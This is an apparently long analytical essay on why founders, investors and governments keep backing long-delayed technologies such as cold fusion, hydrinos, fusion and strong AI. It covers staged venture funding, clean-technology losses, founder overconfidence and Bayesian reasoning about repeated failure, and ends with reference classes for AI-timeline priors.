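The American government returned to cold fusion in 2022, under the name "low-energy nuclear reactions". ARPA-E's *Exploratory Topics* (2022), a funding call from the Department of Energy's agency for high-risk research, offered about $10 million for projects of up to 30 months. Eight teams won grants in February 2023, according to Nuclear News' *ARPA-E picks eight teams to prove—or debunk—low-energy nuclear reactions* (2023). The department wanted them to find out whether the field showed promise or to show conclusively that it did not. On that timetable, most of the work should have finished by early 2026, but ARPA-E does not appear to have published an overall conclusion.

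### The hydrino

In 1991 Randell Mills, a Harvard-trained doctor, proposed that the heat in cold fusion experiments came from hydrogen atoms shrinking, not from fusion. The electron in a hydrogen atom can have only certain energies. Removing it takes 13.6/n² electronvolts, where n is a positive whole number. At n = 1, the ground state, the atom holds its electron most tightly, and the electron has no lower level to fall to.

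Mills's theory adds lower energy levels in which n is a fraction, such as 1/2 or 1/3. *A critical analysis of the hydrino model* explains that atoms would reach these levels without emitting light directly, and Mills holds that they need a catalyst to take up the energy. An atom at n = 1/2 would bind its electron with an energy of 54.4 electronvolts, so falling there from the ordinary ground state would release 40.8 electronvolts. That is about 27 times the 1.5 electronvolts per atom that burning hydrogen releases.

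Quantum mechanics rules this out because confining an electron gives it more energy of motion. If r is the size of the atom and a is its normal radius, 0.053 nanometres, the total energy in electronvolts is roughly:

E = 13.6 × [(a/r)² − 2(a/r)]

The first term is the electron's energy of motion, and the second comes from the pull of the nucleus. At the normal radius the total is −13.6, which matches the measured value. At half the radius it is zero, so the electron is no longer bound, and at a quarter it is +109. Shrinking the atom therefore takes energy, but Mills's theory requires it to release energy. *Orthogonality criterion for banishing hydrino states from standard quantum mechanics* (2007) also rejects hydrinos, because none of the three standard equations for an electron in an atom has a valid hydrino solution.

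Mills's supporters could cite one apparent exception. In *On the hydrino state of the relativistic hydrogen atom*, Naudts found a tightly bound solution to the Klein–Gordon equation, which describes particles without spin. But electrons have spin, and the corresponding solution to the equation that describes them fails a basic mathematical requirement. *The hydrino and other unlikely states* adds that the Klein–Gordon solution disappears if the nucleus has any size, as real nuclei do.

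Mills rejects standard quantum mechanics, so he is not persuaded by the objection that hydrinos conflict with its equations. But those equations predict the light that hydrogen absorbs and emits, and physicists have measured one of hydrogen's transitions to about 15 digits. In 2003 Mills and a colleague reported ultraviolet light that they attributed to hydrinos. The German physicist Hans-Joachim Kunze replied that their instrument could not detect light at the shortest wavelengths they reported, and that those signals therefore had to be errors.

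The energy the company claims would require its machines to produce hydrinos, just as the energy claimed for cold fusion would require neutrons. The hydrinos should also be easy to collect. In 2008 the company announced a 50-kilowatt prototype, which would make about 1.1 kilograms of hydrinos a day at 40.8 electronvolts per atom, or about 220 grams if the atoms fell to n = 1/4. Yet in 2014 Mills said he had not isolated any and that doing so would be "a really, really huge task".

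### Brilliant Light Power

In 1991 Mills founded HydroCatalysis, which later became BlackLight Power and then Brilliant Light Power. The company had raised more than $25 million from about 150 investors, including two electricity companies, by the end of 1999, and over $60 million by January 2006. Roberts, in a favourable article on an energy-investment website, later put the total at $100 million to $120 million. That is about two-thirds of the planned cost of CBN Nano's molecular nanotechnology project, which has shown that it can move atoms.

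The company has repeatedly missed its own dates for bringing a product to market. In 1999 it expected to reach the market within a year, in 2005 within months, and in 2008 within 12 to 18 months. By December 2016 it was planning to lease its latest machine, the SunCell, to homes and businesses (Falls Church News-Press, 2016). In April 2017 it promised prototypes for customers to test later that year (Falls Church News-Press, *The Great Energy Transition*, 2017). It does not appear to have delivered a working product by December 2026.

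Brilliant Light Power says its energy source is real and the remaining problems are engineering ones. It says the SunCell uses hydrogen from water and produces light intense enough for solar cells to turn into electricity. In 2017 it said automatic controls would let it seal the machine and run it for longer. *SunCell Testing Resumes*, an undated supporter's newsletter, quotes the company as saying the SunCell was "back online" after a move that took more than six months. Another issue, *Major SunCell Milestone*, said a demonstration of the light source was expected soon and expressed hope for a breakthrough in 2026.

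The company can also cite unexplained measurements by outsiders. In 1996 NASA researchers tested one of its early cells and measured 1.06 to 1.68 times as much power coming out as going in. They called the result far from compelling and suggested that it might come from hydrogen and oxygen recombining, which also causes errors in cold fusion cells.

### How hot fusion differs

No rival group has confirmed a cold fusion cell or a hydrino reactor the way a British team confirmed Soviet hot fusion results in 1969. Hot fusion had its own mistaken claim in January 1958, when British scientists announced that a machine called ZETA had probably achieved fusion in a hot plasma. They withdrew the claim within months. In 1968, Soviet physicists reported record temperatures in a tokamak. The British team took a laser to Moscow, measured the plasma by a different method and confirmed the result. Other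 laboratories then built working tokamaks.

Better measurements usually make a real effect clearer and tend to shrink an error. Hot fusion's triple product rose for three decades as instruments improved, but the heat from cold fusion cells did not grow, and the most careful tests of nickel powder detected none.

Hot fusion researchers also know how far they still have to go. Blum (2026) reported in *Sam Altman’s fusion startup Helion Energy hits 150 million degree plasma temperature* that Helion's plasma had reached about three-quarters of the temperature the company's preferred fuel needs. Cold fusion and hydrino researchers claimed from the start that they got more energy out than they put in. If they were right, the hardest part was over by 1991, and it is difficult to explain why nobody has since sold even a simple product such as a water heater.

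Supporters of cold fusion can answer that real effects are sometimes erratic at first. Early semiconductor experiments gave inconsistent results because of tiny impurities, and became reliable once chemists learned to remove them. In 1990 it was reasonable to hope that palladium experiments would improve in the same way. That hope is much weaker now, because in more than thirty years nobody has found the impurity or treatment that makes the heat appear on demand.

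### Is a small budget worthwhile?

The best argument for funding cold fusion research is that it costs little and success would be very valuable. *Models for nuclear fusion in the solid state* (2025) quotes ARPA-E's view that a cold fusion power source could be cheap to build and produce little or no radioactive waste. If success were worth $1 trillion, a $10 million programme would break even with a one-in-100,000 chance of achieving it. Berlinguette made a similar case for taking "the long shot" in UBC's *Scientists revisit the cold case of cold fusion*. The Breakthrough Institute's *Fusion Runs Hot and Cold* argues that academics have wrongly treated the field as pseudoscience. Such a taboo can discourage people who could test it well. Google's money also paid for better calorimeters and new ways to load metals with hydrogen, which are useful whether or not cold fusion exists.

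But nobody can measure a one-in-100,000 chance, and the same calculation would justify funding almost any claim with a large enough prize. The estimate must also be of this particular programme's chance of success, which should fall with each good experiment that finds nothing. Supporters can dismiss such experiments by saying the conditions were wrong, as the Energy Research Advisory Board panel noticed in 1989. A funder can limit this problem by asking them to specify the conditions in advance and agree on what result would count against their claim. Both government reviews favoured modest support for well-designed individual experiments and opposed a dedicated programme, and that position still seems about right.

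Public money for hydrinos is harder to justify, because Brilliant Light Power could settle whether they produce energy by testing its own machine, the SunCell. Burning hydrogen and oxygen releases about 16 megajoules per kilogram, so a sealed 100-kilogram box of the two gases could supply 50 kilowatts for about nine hours. If a SunCell of that weight ran at the same power for two days in an independent laboratory, with nothing supplied from outside, no chemical fuel could explain the output.

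## Why founders and investors keep returning

Most attempts at a long-delayed technology fail, but investors can still make money on average if the payoff from a success is large enough and they can stop funding early. Some investors also sell their shares at a profit before anyone knows whether the technology works. Founders have other reasons to keep trying, and many expect to succeed sooner than they will.

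### What paying in stages is worth

Suppose a company needs $100 million to find out whether its device will work. The first stage costs $10 million and succeeds 10% of the time. The second costs $90 million and succeeds 20% of the time, which leaves the investor with a stake worth $3 billion. The overall chance of success is 2%. An investor who commits all the money at the start can expect, in millions of dollars:

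0.02 × 3,000 − 100 = −40

An investor who pays for the second stage only if the first one succeeds can expect:

0.10 × (0.20 × 3,000 − 90) − 10 = +41

The odds are the same in both cases, so the $81 million difference comes from keeping the second payment in the 90% of cases where the first stage fails. The staged investor still loses money 98% of the time, but usually loses only $10 million.

This works only if the first stage predicts the final result well. Suppose the first stage is an impressive demonstration that has no bearing on whether the product will work. One company in ten still passes, but its chance of success remains 2%. The second stage then costs $90 million for a stake worth $60 million on average, so neither the second stage nor the demonstration is worth funding. At these prices, passing must raise the chance of success from 2% to more than 6.3% for the first stage to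 be worth its cost.

A milestone can also be too easy. If half of all companies pass, including every one that will eventually succeed, passing only doubles the chance of success, from 2% to 4%, and the plan is worth $5 million instead of $41 million. Helion made its Polaris milestone easier by changing the goal from net electricity to any electricity from fusion.

Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, argue that venture firms make their money by testing many startups and investing heavily in the few that pass. They looked at American startups that first raised venture capital between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended in a loss for their investors. Only 6% returned more than five times the money invested, but those few produced about half of the total return.

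Experienced investors could not tell in advance which companies would return the most. At one successful venture firm, the scores partners gave companies when first investing had a correlation of 0.1 with the companies' eventual returns, so they accounted for about 1% of the variation. The partners had already turned down the proposals they liked least, and they may have been good at that, but their scores barely predicted returns among the companies they funded.

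The cost of the test matters as much as the odds of success. In the example above, the investor could afford to pay up to $51 million for the first stage. Kerr and colleagues describe TerraPower, a nuclear fission company backed by Bill Gates. To test its design, it would once have had to build an entire power plant for several billion dollars, but supercomputers let its engineers simulate the inside of the reactor first. A founder may therefore be sensible to return to an old idea even if it looks no more likely to work than before, because testing it has become cheaper.

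Investors also take more of these chances when money is plentiful. A company that passes its first stage still has to raise the next $90 million, and in a bad year it may fail to, even if its technology is sound. Kerr and colleagues report that startups that first raise money in busy markets fail most often, but are worth more when they succeed. American companies raised $412.7 billion in the first half of 2026, more than in any previous full year, according to Axios (2026). Fusion's record funding in the same period therefore partly reflects how much money investors had to spend.

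### The clean-technology losses

Clean technology was an expensive test of this reasoning. In 2007 John Doerr of the venture firm Kleiner Perkins called green technology "bigger than the Internet" and possibly the greatest economic opportunity of the century. Many other investors agreed. Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan estimated in *Venture Capital and Cleantech* (2016) that venture firms put more than $25 billion into the field between 2006 and 2011 and lost over half of it. More than 90% of the companies that raised their first main round after 2007 failed to return the original investment.

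The results varied enormously by type of company:

| Type of company | Returned per dollar invested |
|---|---|
| New materials, chemicals and processes | About 17 cents |
| New combinations of existing hardware | 5 cents |
| Software | About $3.50 |
| Financing and installing proven technology | 25 cents |
| Other, such as recycling and consulting | 20 cents |

Gaddy and colleagues blame the cost and slowness of the tests. Companies with new science often spent hundreds of millions of dollars on factories while still developing the technology, about ten times what investors would have spent to test a software idea. If the first stage in the example cost $60 million instead of $10 million, the staged plan would lose $9 million on average. The companies also had to compete with cheap established fuel and electricity, and large energy firms rarely wanted to acquire them.

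These estimates are rough. Gaddy and colleagues worked from public data, assumed that early investors owned 12% of each company, and counted a company as worthless if it had raised nothing for three years. The period they studied excludes Tesla, whose first main investors in 2004 had made about 26 times their money by the time it listed. Cambridge Associates' *Clean Tech Company Performance Statistics* (2026), which uses the financial statements of venture and private equity funds, shows somewhat better returns. Early-stage investments first made between 2005 and 2009 had paid back 60 cents on the dollar by the end of 2025, before fees, and the remaining holdings were worth about another 10 cents.

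The cause is also disputed. *The Role of Venture Capital and Governments in Clean Energy* (van den Heuvel and Popp, 2022) used data on nearly 150,000 American companies and found no clear evidence that high capital needs or long development times explained the failures. Digital energy companies, which need less capital, did no better than other energy startups. The paper instead attributes the failures to weak demand and the difficulty of earning enormous profits from a product as uniform as electricity.

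Part of the evidence comes from a surprise election result. In January 2010 a Republican won the late Ted Kennedy's Senate seat, which made a national climate law much less likely. Investors then became less willing to fund clean-energy startups. This is good evidence that investors care about future demand, but it does not show why the companies they had already funded failed.

Biotechnology companies also spend heavily for many years, yet venture firms keep funding them. Kerr and colleagues attribute this largely to drug companies, which will buy a startup after an experiment has raised a drug's chance of success from, say, 0.1% to 5%. The early investors are then paid without financing the rest of the work. A startup can therefore survive high costs if somebody will buy its half-finished product. Fusion companies have the same high costs as the failed solar companies and will also sell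 electricity, but demand looks more promising for them because Google and Microsoft have already agreed to buy some of their power.

Doerr was right that the market would be huge. Rhodium Group's *Clean Investment Monitor* (2026) reports that annual global investment in clean technology reached nearly $2 trillion in 2025, three times the 2018 figure, although it fell 17% in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier. Much of the growth came from cheap silicon solar panels, the product that had ruined many of the startups.

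Venture investors have come back too, but mostly to different companies. They put $26.1 billion into climate technology in the first half of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier, according to CTVC's *H1'26 climate tech funding up 55% to $26bn, thanks to data centers* (2026). About a third went to low-carbon data centres, and the number of deals fell to a five-year low. Investors still fund some expensive new hardware, and unusually large early investments in fission and fusion helped raise the total.

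It is too soon to know whether this second wave will do better. Cambridge Associates reports that early-stage clean-technology investments first made between 2020 and 2024 were worth 1.6 times their cost at the end of 2025. But investors had received only 10 cents in cash for each dollar invested, so nearly all of that value depended on estimates of what their shares would sell for. Northvolt, a Swedish battery maker once among the sector's favourites, failed in 2025, as CTVC's *H1 2025 Climate Tech Investment* (2025) noted.

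### Selling shares before there is a product

An investor can profit from a company that has no working product by selling the shares to someone else. Suppose a fund pays $5 million for a tenth of a young company. Later funding rounds halve its share to 5%, and the company then lists on the stock market at a value of $1 billion. The fund's stake is now worth $50 million, ten times what it paid, even if the company has never sold a product. If the fund sells its stake, the buyers take on the risk that the product will never work.

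Several biofuel companies followed this course. Amyris, which engineered microbes to turn sugar into diesel, sold its first public shares at more than $17 each. By 2016 they traded at less than a tenth of that price. KiOR, which planned to make fuel from plant waste, listed in 2011 and filed for bankruptcy in 2014. Gaddy and colleagues count such listings as successes for the early investors, and warn that this makes their biofuel results look too good. But early investors usually have to hold their shares for about six months after a listing, so some may have missed the best prices.

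General Fusion is a current example. CTVC put its implied value at $1 billion when it listed, with important technical milestones still two years away. The company's announcement listed the possibility that it might never generate revenue among its risks (General Fusion, 2026). On the first day, the shares rose from $9.12 to more than $22, fell below $10 and recovered to about $12 by midday (Reevely, 2026, *General Fusion shares begin trading on Nasdaq after SPAC deal finalized*). The listing gave early shareholders a way to sell, but not necessarily a good return. They had put in over $400 million, so even at the full $1 billion, their money had grown on average at most about two and a half times, and some of it had been invested for two decades.

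TAE Technologies, a fusion company founded in 1998, took a less common route in December 2025, when it agreed to merge with Trump Media, the owner of a social network. The deal priced each TAE share at $53.89. Fortune (2025) reported that TAE had raised more than $1.3 billion from investors including Google and Chevron. A merger with a listed company can give such investors shares they can sell, long after an ordinary ten-year fund would have wanted its money back.

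Fund managers have another reason to keep investing. They often charge about 2% of the fund each year plus a fifth of the profits, so a $500 million fund could pay its managers as much as $100 million over ten years even if every company failed. They still need good results to raise their next fund, but a rising valuation can help them do that years before the final result is known. Kerr and colleagues cite evidence that some venture firms take companies public too early to build a reputation.

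Early sales help explain why investors could value Helion at $15.5 billion while its dates were slipping. They are only part of the explanation, because each seller needs a buyer, and at some point buyers must believe in the product or believe that someone else does.

### Branwen's argument about timing

The clean-technology investors who lost money were often right about the future but wrong about when it would arrive. Gwern Branwen's *Timing Technology* argues that this is the usual pattern. General Magic, an American company that began as an Apple project in 1989, planned for a future of networked pocket devices with touchscreens. It was right, but smartphones took off only in the late 2000s, and Apple and Google made most of the money.

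Branwen argues that knowing what will happen is of little use to an investor. If you were certain that household robots were about to become a huge industry, you could buy shares in every listed robot company, but a private company might drive them all out of business. You could wait until the winner was obvious, but by then its shares would be expensive. Researchers are unlikely to tell you that the time is wrong, because they would be recommending an end to their own funding.

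If nobody can identify the right moment, somebody has to keep trying. Branwen compares the problem to a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. A gambler who always plays the machine that has paid best so far may never discover a better one, while one who plays them all equally wastes money on the bad ones. A method called Thompson sampling avoids both mistakes by having the gambler play each machine with a probability equal to the current estimated chance that it is the best. If those chances are 70%, 25% and 5% for three machines, the gambler plays them in those proportions and revises the estimates after every result. The gambler plays a machine that keeps losing less and less often, but never rules it out completely.

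Technologies also improve between attempts, like slot machines whose odds change over time. A gambler who knows this has to keep trying the machines that lost before, at a low, steady rate. Branwen suggests that a venture firm could deliberately retry a good idea 2.5 years after it fails, then after another 5, 10 and 20 years. At $10 million for each first-stage test, the four retries would cost $40 million over nearly four decades, a small price if the idea might eventually support an industry.

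The comparison is better as advice than as a description of what investors do. Thompson sampling spreads attempts out in proportion to the evidence, while investors tend to arrive and leave together. Branwen acknowledges this, and doubts that the world learned much from so many green-energy companies failing at once. Most of his examples are also ideas that eventually worked, so they can't show how often forecasts of what will happen are right. And retrying makes sense only if something relevant could have changed. Virtual reality improved because screens became cheaper, but no price change would give the hydrogen atom a lower energy level, so the argument gives little reason to retry the hydrino. How quickly retries should become rarer depends on how much each failure should lower one's confidence in the idea.

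### What is good for society and bad for the founder

Even well-timed retries need people willing to make them. Suppose a founder has a 2% chance of making $50 million after ten years of work. That chance is worth $1 million on average, less than the $1.5 million the founder would earn over the same period in a job paying $150,000 a year. But if success would also bring everyone else $5 billion in benefits, the attempt is worth $100 million on average to society, so it is worth making even though the founder would do better financially, on average, by taking the job.

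A venture fund can spread its risk over twenty companies, but a founder can start only a few in a lifetime. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, a founder who makes four has a 92% chance of failing at all of them. Branwen concludes that fast progress depends on "crazy people" who take risks that a careful calculation would not justify. This argument fits founders who spend years on an unfashionable idea before anyone will fund it, but it applies less to those who can pay themselves a good salary from investors' money, as many in fusion and AI now can.

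### The most optimistic team

The people who start these companies are not a random sample of those who understand the technology. Suppose ten teams each estimate when a technology will be ready. Their estimates are unbiased, meaning that they are right on average, but they have a standard deviation of eight years, so about two-thirds fall within eight years of the true date. The team with the earliest date is the most likely to start a company and the most attractive to an impatient investor. For ten independent estimates that follow a normal distribution, the earliest is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean:

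1.54 × 8 ≈ 12 years

The most optimistic team will therefore be about 12 years too early on average, even though no team is dishonest or biased toward optimism. With 50 teams, that average rises to about 18 years. So a growing field can produce more extreme promises even if its experts become no more optimistic.

Real teams read the same papers and make some of the same mistakes, which reduces the effect. If half of the variance in their estimates came from shared errors, the earliest of ten estimates would be about nine years earlier than the average. Investors could allow for this by adding a decade to every date they hear. But a founder who added the decade voluntarily would have to compete for money with founders who had not.

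The same selection affects judgements about whether a technology can work at all. If a thousand physicists and chemists examine the evidence for cold fusion, the ten who are most convinced will be the ones still working on it years later. An outsider can learn very little from their confidence, because some people would have been that confident even if the effect did not exist.

Founders also tend to be overconfident, which adds to the error. In a 1988 study, Arnold Cooper and colleagues asked 2,994 Americans who had recently started or bought a business about its chances. Of these, 81% put their odds of success at seven in ten or better, and a third said they were certain to succeed. Only 39% gave such good odds to other businesses like theirs. Most of them ran small, ordinary firms, so the figures may not apply to physicists starting fusion companies, but there is no obvious reason to expect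 people with much bolder plans to be less confident.

An experiment by the economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo, published in 1999, suggests why markets become overcrowded. Volunteers chose whether to enter a contest in which only the top-ranked players would make money. More of them entered when their rank depended on skill at a quiz than when it depended on chance. The effect was strongest among people who had signed up knowing that skill would count. They seemed to forget that the other volunteers had also signed up because they thought they were good at quizzes.

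Some investors look for this trait. In a passage Branwen reproduces, Scott Kupor of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz writes that a person has to be "partly delusional" to start a company, given the odds. When the firm was raising its first fund, its founders described the quality they wanted as "egomaniacal", but dropped the word after it alarmed potential investors. Kupor's point is reasonable, since a founder who gives up easily will not survive several bad years. But a firm that chooses founders for their refusal to doubt should not rely on their predictions of when a technology will be ready.

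### How promises become obligations

Governments and industries commit to the same future for reasons beyond individual optimism. In the 1990s the Dutch scholars Harro van Lente and Arie Rip described how a shared promise can turn into a duty. Researchers first promise a result to win support. If a funding agency accepts the promise, it sets up a programme with goals and deadlines, and the researchers then have to pursue what they had only suggested was possible. Other laboratories and companies join because they fear being left behind, which makes the promise look more credible.

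Moore's law is the best-known success of this kind. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. Chipmakers and their suppliers came to treat the forecast as a timetable. Each company expected its rivals to meet it and spent what was needed to keep up, which helped the forecast hold for decades.

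A shared promise can help people coordinate, but they may still lack the knowledge to fulfil it. The American fusion act of 1980 set an official target date but did not lead to a plant. Obligations can also keep a project going after its original schedule has become meaningless. ITER's partners are bound by an international agreement and have built much of the machine, so withdrawing would be costly and embarrassing even for a partner that had lost faith in the project. Kerr and colleagues observe that large organisations generally struggle to end failing projects, partly because managers' careers depend on them, whereas some of the best venture firms abandon companies unusually often.

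Distance from the work can make promises harder to question. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied missile guidance in the 1980s, found that the people most certain about a technology were often those who supported it but did not produce the evidence. Engineers who took the measurements knew the weak points, and outsiders had no reason to be loyal, so both groups were less certain. Investors and officials usually belong to the confident group in the middle. Fusion fits this pattern, since some of the most detailed doubts about Helion come from other plasma physicists.

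### Mission, prestige and rivalry

Many founders and investors want the result itself. In an article reproduced by the Clean Energy Trust, Gaddy and colleagues wrote that the venture firms were drawn in by grand visions of "making a fortune while saving the planet." After the losses, Bill Gates and other billionaires pledged money to clean-energy companies without expecting a quick return. An investor who values cheap, clean power for its own sake can reasonably accept odds that a pension fund would refuse, provided the money is their own.

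A grand goal also helps a company hire. Kupor writes that venture firms want founders who can attract engineers, customers and later investors with a story about the mission. Some evidence suggests that scientists will accept lower pay for work they value. The economist Scott Stern compared job offers to the same young biologists and found that companies that let them do and publish research offered lower salaries. A startup that aims at fusion or strong AI may similarly get better staff for the same pay than one making a slightly improved pump, which gives founders a practical reason to choose the harder goal.

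Prestige and national rivalry are harder to measure. In its listing announcement, General Fusion mentioned its place at the top of a *Time* magazine ranking and described nations as "racing" to commercialise fusion. A company that wants public money has an interest in describing a race. But rivalry sometimes does lead to investment. American companies responded to Japan's Fifth Generation project by forming a research consortium of their own.

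### Which explanation fits which case

Staged returns best explain the investment in Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which tested its magnet before raising most of the money for a reactor. An analyst quoted by Sherwood News compared the company to a baseball player trying for a single, and TAE to one swinging for a grand slam. The chance to sell shares before a plant exists matters more for General Fusion and TAE, which have needed money for more than two decades. Governments fund fusion more because of international obligations and the hope of abundant energy than because they expect a profit.

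Household robots are the clearest case for Branwen's argument. Motors, cameras and AI have improved since the 1980s, so each new generation of companies is testing something its predecessors could not. But the usual milestone is a demonstration video, which is weak evidence of reliability. Investors who fund companies in stages therefore get less protection than they may think, and the most optimistic founders can set the timelines.

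The prospect of venture returns explains relatively little of the investment in molecular nanotechnology, because its most committed backers, Zyvex's founder and CBN Nano's owner, were not venture funds. The broader American nanotechnology programme is a better example of a shared promise, since Drexler's vision helped win political support for it.

The main reason for pursuing strong AI changed over time. Mission and prestige mattered most when OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, because nobody could then say what a general AI would earn or when. The scaling laws later gave investors a nearly ideal first stage, because they could use small models to predict the performance of large ones at a much lower cost. Once there was revenue, investors no longer had to rely on the vision alone.

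Carmakers probably invested more out of fear of being left behind than because of any careful estimate of returns. Ford and BMW both promised in 2016 to have a self-driving vehicle by 2021, and a rival that named no date would have seemed to be falling behind. Alphabet's funding of Waymo fits the staged model better, since it continued as the cars passed increasingly difficult tests on public roads.

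Selection best explains the continued investment in Brilliant Light Power. The company needed to find only about 150 believers in its first eight years, among everyone in the world with money to invest, and it set and judged most of its own milestones. Google's cold fusion project differed because it was a cheap first stage with tests it could fail.

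## How far repeated failure should lower belief

Each failed attempt at a technology should make people less confident that anyone can build it. How much less depends on how surprising the failure would be if the technology were feasible. An infeasible technology will certainly still be missing after 70 years of work. Let F be the chance that a feasible one would be missing too. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

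odds that it is feasible now = odds at the start × F

An 80% probability that a technology is feasible is the same as odds of 4 to 1. If half of all feasible technologies would still be missing by now, the technology's absence lowers those odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. If nearly all of them would still be missing, the odds hardly change. Most disagreements about what a long delay shows are therefore disagreements about what share of feasible technologies would still be missing.

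### The letter in the desk

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, asked people to imagine looking for a letter. An assistant puts letters in the desk 80% of the time and somewhere else the other 20%. The desk has eight drawers, and a letter in the desk is equally likely to be in any of them. You open the drawers one by one and find nothing.

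One of the students they tested found an easy way to solve this. Each drawer has a 10% chance of holding the letter, so the 20% chance that it is elsewhere can count as two more places. After four empty drawers, six of the ten places are left, and four of those are in the desk. The chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen to 4/6, or 67%, while the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen to 1/6, or 17%. In general, with n drawers, a starting probability L₀ and i empty drawers so far:

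chance that it is in the desk = L₀(n − i) / (n − i × L₀)

chance that it is in the next drawer = L₀ / (n − i × L₀)

| Empty drawers | In the desk | In the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

So a searcher can reasonably become more doubtful that the letter is in the desk and, at the same time, more hopeful that it is in the next drawer.

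Few people work this out. Falk and colleagues gave 61 American students two problems each, about the desk or about waiting for a late bus that might have stopped running. No student who had to give probabilities got all three right, and only 12 of the 61 saw that one chance falls while the other rises. In two-thirds of the answers, students kept one number fixed. Some said the letter had an 80% chance of being in the desk however many drawers were empty. Others took off ten percentage points for each empty drawer, which gives 10% after seven drawers instead of the correct 33%. People make similar mistakes about technology when they ignore a record of failure, or when they lower their estimate by the same amount after every failure.

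The students did better with a desk that had ten drawers, two of them locked, which makes the two extra places visible. In one group, 18 of 54 solved this version, but none of the 54 could then solve the equivalent bus problem.

Some research does resemble a search through drawers. After Alphonse Laveran discovered the malaria parasite in 1880, scientists could test soil, water and animals to find out how it spread. In *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, Benkert and Letina (2024) modelled a researcher with a range of possible projects, at most one of which can succeed. The researcher starts with the cheapest, and each failure makes every remaining project more promising. They proved that if the search is worth starting, the researcher should never stop completely, although spending should shrink towards zero as the remaining projects get more expensive. If there is a 20% chance that no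 project can work, there is at least a 20% chance that the search will go on forever.

Benkert and Letina conclude that outsiders should be slow to call a persistent researcher stubborn. But their proof requires an untested project that costs only slightly more than the last one, which many technologies don't offer. After a tokamak fails, the next one to try may cost ten times as much. Their argument therefore supports small, continuing efforts much better than it supports large budgets.

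### When there is no list to work through

Falk and colleagues also considered an absent-minded professor who forgets which drawers she has opened. If the letter is in the desk, each search has the same one-in-eight chance of finding it, however many have failed. After seven failed searches, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen to 61%, and the chance that the next search finds it has fallen from 10% to under 8%.

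A technology with a constant hazard rate behaves like the professor's letter. Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of being feasible and, if feasible, takes 50 years on average to arrive. Its hazard rate is then 2% a year, and the chance that a feasible technology still hasn't arrived after t years is e^(−t/50). After 70 years that chance is 0.247, so the odds of feasibility fall from 4:1 to about 1:1, or 50%. A feasible technology has an 18.1% chance of arriving in any given decade, so the overall chance of arrival in the next decade falls from 14.5% at the start (0.8 × 18.1%) to 9% after 70 years.

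Another technology might have the same 80% chance of being feasible and the same average wait of 50 years, but be certain to arrive within a century if feasible, with an equal chance of arriving in each of the ten decades. Each decade then corresponds to one drawer.

| Years without success | Feasible (ten decades) | Next decade (ten decades) | Feasible (constant hazard) | Next decade (constant hazard) |
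|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 8% | 80% | 14.5% |
| 30 | 74% | 11% | 69% | 12% |
| 70 | 55% | 18% | 50% | 9% |
| 90 | 29% | 29% | 40% | 7% |

After 70 years of failure, the two models nearly agree about whether the technology is feasible, but the ten-decade model gives twice the chance of success in the next decade. It assumes that a feasible technology will succeed within ten decades, so each failed decade leaves fewer in which success could come. The constant-hazard model sets no such limit, so past failures don't change the chance that a feasible technology succeeds in the next decade.

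Founders often talk about failed attempts as if they were searching a desk, where each empty drawer leaves fewer to check. Thomas Edison supposedly said that he had not failed, but had found 10,000 ways that don't work. That is encouraging only if there aren't millions of other ways left to try, and if his tests were good enough to rule out the ones that failed.

Repeated failure may be a poor test of an approach, because a sound approach to a hard problem can also fail for years. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) considers a researcher who does not know whether a failure means a bad approach or a hard problem. Suppose two approaches to the same problem, A and B, each have a 50% chance of being sound, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A sound approach succeeds within a year 90% of the time if the problem is easy and 10% of the time if it is hard, while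 an unsound one never succeeds. After A fails for a year, the chance that it is sound drops to 33%. If B then also fails for a year, the chance that A is sound rises to 38%, because the problem now looks harder and A's failure counts for less.

Wu shows that the best strategy in such cases is to alternate between trying new approaches and going back to abandoned ones. A researcher who knew the difficulty from the start would have no reason to go back. Wu's result gives a second justification for the retries that Branwen recommends, and it applies even when no component has become cheaper.

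### Missing a confident date

Failure should lower belief much more once the expected dates have passed. Commenters on a 2011 forum thread, *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?*, worked through several patterns for when AI might arrive. Each started in 2000 with a 90% chance that AI was possible and an average arrival date of 2050. If AI had not arrived by 2050, the chance that it was possible would fall only to between 77% and 82%, depending on the pattern.

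The patterns then give different results. If there is no AI by 2080, belief is still 65% with a constant hazard, 47% if AI required five breakthroughs in a row, and about 1% if the forecaster had put two-thirds of the probability between 2040 and 2060 in a bell-shaped curve. A forecaster who claimed to know the date closely should therefore give up almost completely once it is 30 years past, while one who admitted to great uncertainty can stay fairly hopeful.

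### Davidson's forecast for AI

Estimating a hazard rate is hard when nobody has ever built the technology. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases: after n failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2). But before any failures, the rule gives 1/2. Someone who applied it in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth summer project on AI, counting each year as a trial, would have given strong AI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten.

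Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, replaced the 1/2 with a more sensible starting estimate. If the first trial has a 1/N chance of success, then after n failures the next one has a chance of:

1 / (N + n/v)

The number v sets how firmly the forecaster holds the starting estimate, so failures change the estimate less when v is larger. Davidson usually set v to 1 and N to 300, with each year since 1956 as a trial. After 65 failed years, the chance for the next year is 1/365, or 0.27%, compared with 0.33% at the start. The drop is small because the model gave an 82% chance of seeing 65 failures in a row. If the first-year chance had been 1/50, it would have fallen by more than half, to 1/115.

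To choose the starting estimate, Davidson used four reference classes:

| Reference class | First-year chance it suggests |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Between 1/300 and 1/50 |
| Major technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or too many would arrive each decade |
| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1/130 |
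| Well-known mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 |

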